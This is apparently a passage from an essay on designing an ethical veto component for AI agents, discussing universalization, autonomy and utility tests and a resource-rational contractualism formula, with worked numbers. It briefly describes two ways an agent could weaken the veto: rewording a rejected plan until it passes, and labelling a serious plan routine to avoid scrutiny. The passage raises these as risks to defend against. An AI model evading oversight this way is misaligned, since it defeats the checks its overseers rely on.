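Testing only the riskier actions also raises the share of vetoes that are correct. Suppose a quick screen picks out 1,000 actions that include 80 of the 100 wrong ones. With the original error rates, the test catches 64 of the 80 and wrongly blocks 46 of the other 920. About 58% of vetoes are correct, and the reviews take about nine hours. However, 36 wrong actions go ahead instead of 20.

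Letting the agent reword and resubmit a rejected plan also weakens the veto. If each wording of a wrong plan has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five wordings passes is about 67%. The system therefore needs to detect reworded plans and limit the number of attempts.

### Two companion tests

Besides universalization, Kim and colleagues require an action to satisfy principles of autonomy and utility.

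The autonomy principle forbids an action plan that the agent must rationally believe to be incompatible with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Agent a's plan C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a) is consistent with b's plan C′(b) ⇒ᵦ A′(b) if:

◇ₐ P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ¬◇ₐ P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

In words, either a can rationally believe that both actions could happen together, or a can't rationally believe that both sets of reasons could apply at once. Suppose b plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming. A car is coming that b hasn't noticed, and a pulls b back. The two actions conflict, but the reasons can't both apply, because b planned to cross only if the road was clear. So a has used force without violating b's autonomy.

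Kim and colleagues base this principle on universality as well. If I think my reasons justify overriding your plans, I must accept that someone with the same reasons could override mine. I would then be deciding not to do what I decide to do. Stopping an unethical plan doesn't count as a violation, so the principle permits self-defence.

The utility principle requires the agent to be able to rationally believe that its action produces at least as much total expected utility as any available alternative that satisfies the other two principles. If S is the set of those alternatives and u(A) is the total expected utility of action A in the circumstances, the condition is:

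◇ₐ ( u(A) ≥ u(B) for every B in S )

In the paper's example, a driver joins a busy road without waiting for a gap. In some countries other drivers expect this and make room. Where they don't, merging this way may cause a crash, so the driver should wait.

These principles catch several wrongs that the universalization test can miss.

| Missed veto | Autonomy principle | Utility principle |
|---|---|---|
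| Killing out of hatred | Blocks it, because death ends the victim's plans | Normally blocks it |
| Killing one person for organs that save five | Blocks it | Would favour it, but the autonomy principle has already removed the option |
| Driving on the left in France | May allow it if a crash is not certain | Blocks it |
| Dumping solvent to save £100, at a cost to others of £3,000 | Unclear, because people can still carry out most of their plans | Blocks it |
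| Telling a seller the most one's client will pay | Allows it | Allows it, because a higher price only moves money from buyer to seller |

The autonomy principle handles risk poorly. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who can avoid a pedestrian only by braking hard, with another car close behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because hitting the pedestrian would certainly conflict with the pedestrian's plans, while the car behind might stop in time. That seems right, but under the formula, it matters only whether avoiding a crash is possible. The driver in front would still have to brake if the car behind were almost certain to crash and kill its own driver.

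Used as a veto, the utility principle has the opposite problem. It forbids every option except the best, so it would block a good letter if a slightly clearer one were available. A designer could block only actions that are worse than an alternative by a large margin, but would have to choose the margin.

Adding tests also adds false vetoes. If each of three independent tests wrongly blocked 5% of acceptable actions, together they would block about 14%, or 1,412 of the 9,900 acceptable actions in the earlier example. A designer could instead use one companion test only when universalization gives no verdict, or in the kinds of cases universalization is known to miss.

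### When a costly test is worth running

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide which test to run. Contractualism is the view that people should act on principles they could agree to under fair conditions. Working out what everyone would agree to takes a lot of effort, so the paper proposes that AI systems choose among approximations that take less. Following an existing rule takes the least effort, while negotiation between the people affected is the most accurate method but slow. Universalization is in between, because it doesn't model how each person would bargain.

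The paper suggests choosing the method m that maximizes:

E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

xₘ is the arrangement that method m recommends, and Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with not cooperating. The formula multiplies everyone's gains together, subtracts the cost C of using the method, and takes the expected value E.

Suppose two neighbours are affected. An existing rule would give them gains of 2 and 3, for a product of 6, at no cost. Universalization would give 2 and 4, for a product of 8, at a cost of 1. Simulated bargaining would give 3 and 3, for a product of 9, at a cost of 4. Subtracting the costs from the products leaves 6, 7 and 5, so universalization is best. If every gain were ten times as large and the costs stayed the same, the results would be 600, 799 and 896, and bargaining would be best.

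The formula needs more work before a component could use it, because its answer depends on the units. Measuring both gains and costs in units a tenth of the size would make the products 100 times as large but the costs only ten times as large. The values would become 600, 790 and 860, so bargaining would score highest although only the units had changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one of several possible versions.

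They also tested the general idea on language models, using rules and simulated bargaining but not universalization. In 240 cases, an AI agent had to decide whether to break a common rule, for example by opening a protected file when the colleague who owned it was unreachable. Following the rule was correct in the 120 easy cases, and in the other 120, breaking it would benefit everyone involved.

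Models told to follow rules wrote little but often gave wrong answers in the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake fell in between. The negotiation result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers defined the correct answers as those an ideal negotiation would reach. Breaking the rule was the correct answer in every hard case, so these cases also show more about avoiding false vetoes than missed ones.

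This suggests that a veto component should use fixed rules for routine actions, universalization for new plans that many others might copy, and human judgment for serious or disputed cases. The designers should decide what counts as serious, because an agent that decided this itself could avoid scrutiny by calling a plan routine.

Stored verdicts also need review when the facts change. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party to which every affected neighbour has agreed. A component that had stored "no loud music after ten" would block the party. If it had also stored the reason, that neighbours need sleep, it could detect that the reason doesn't apply that night and recheck the case.
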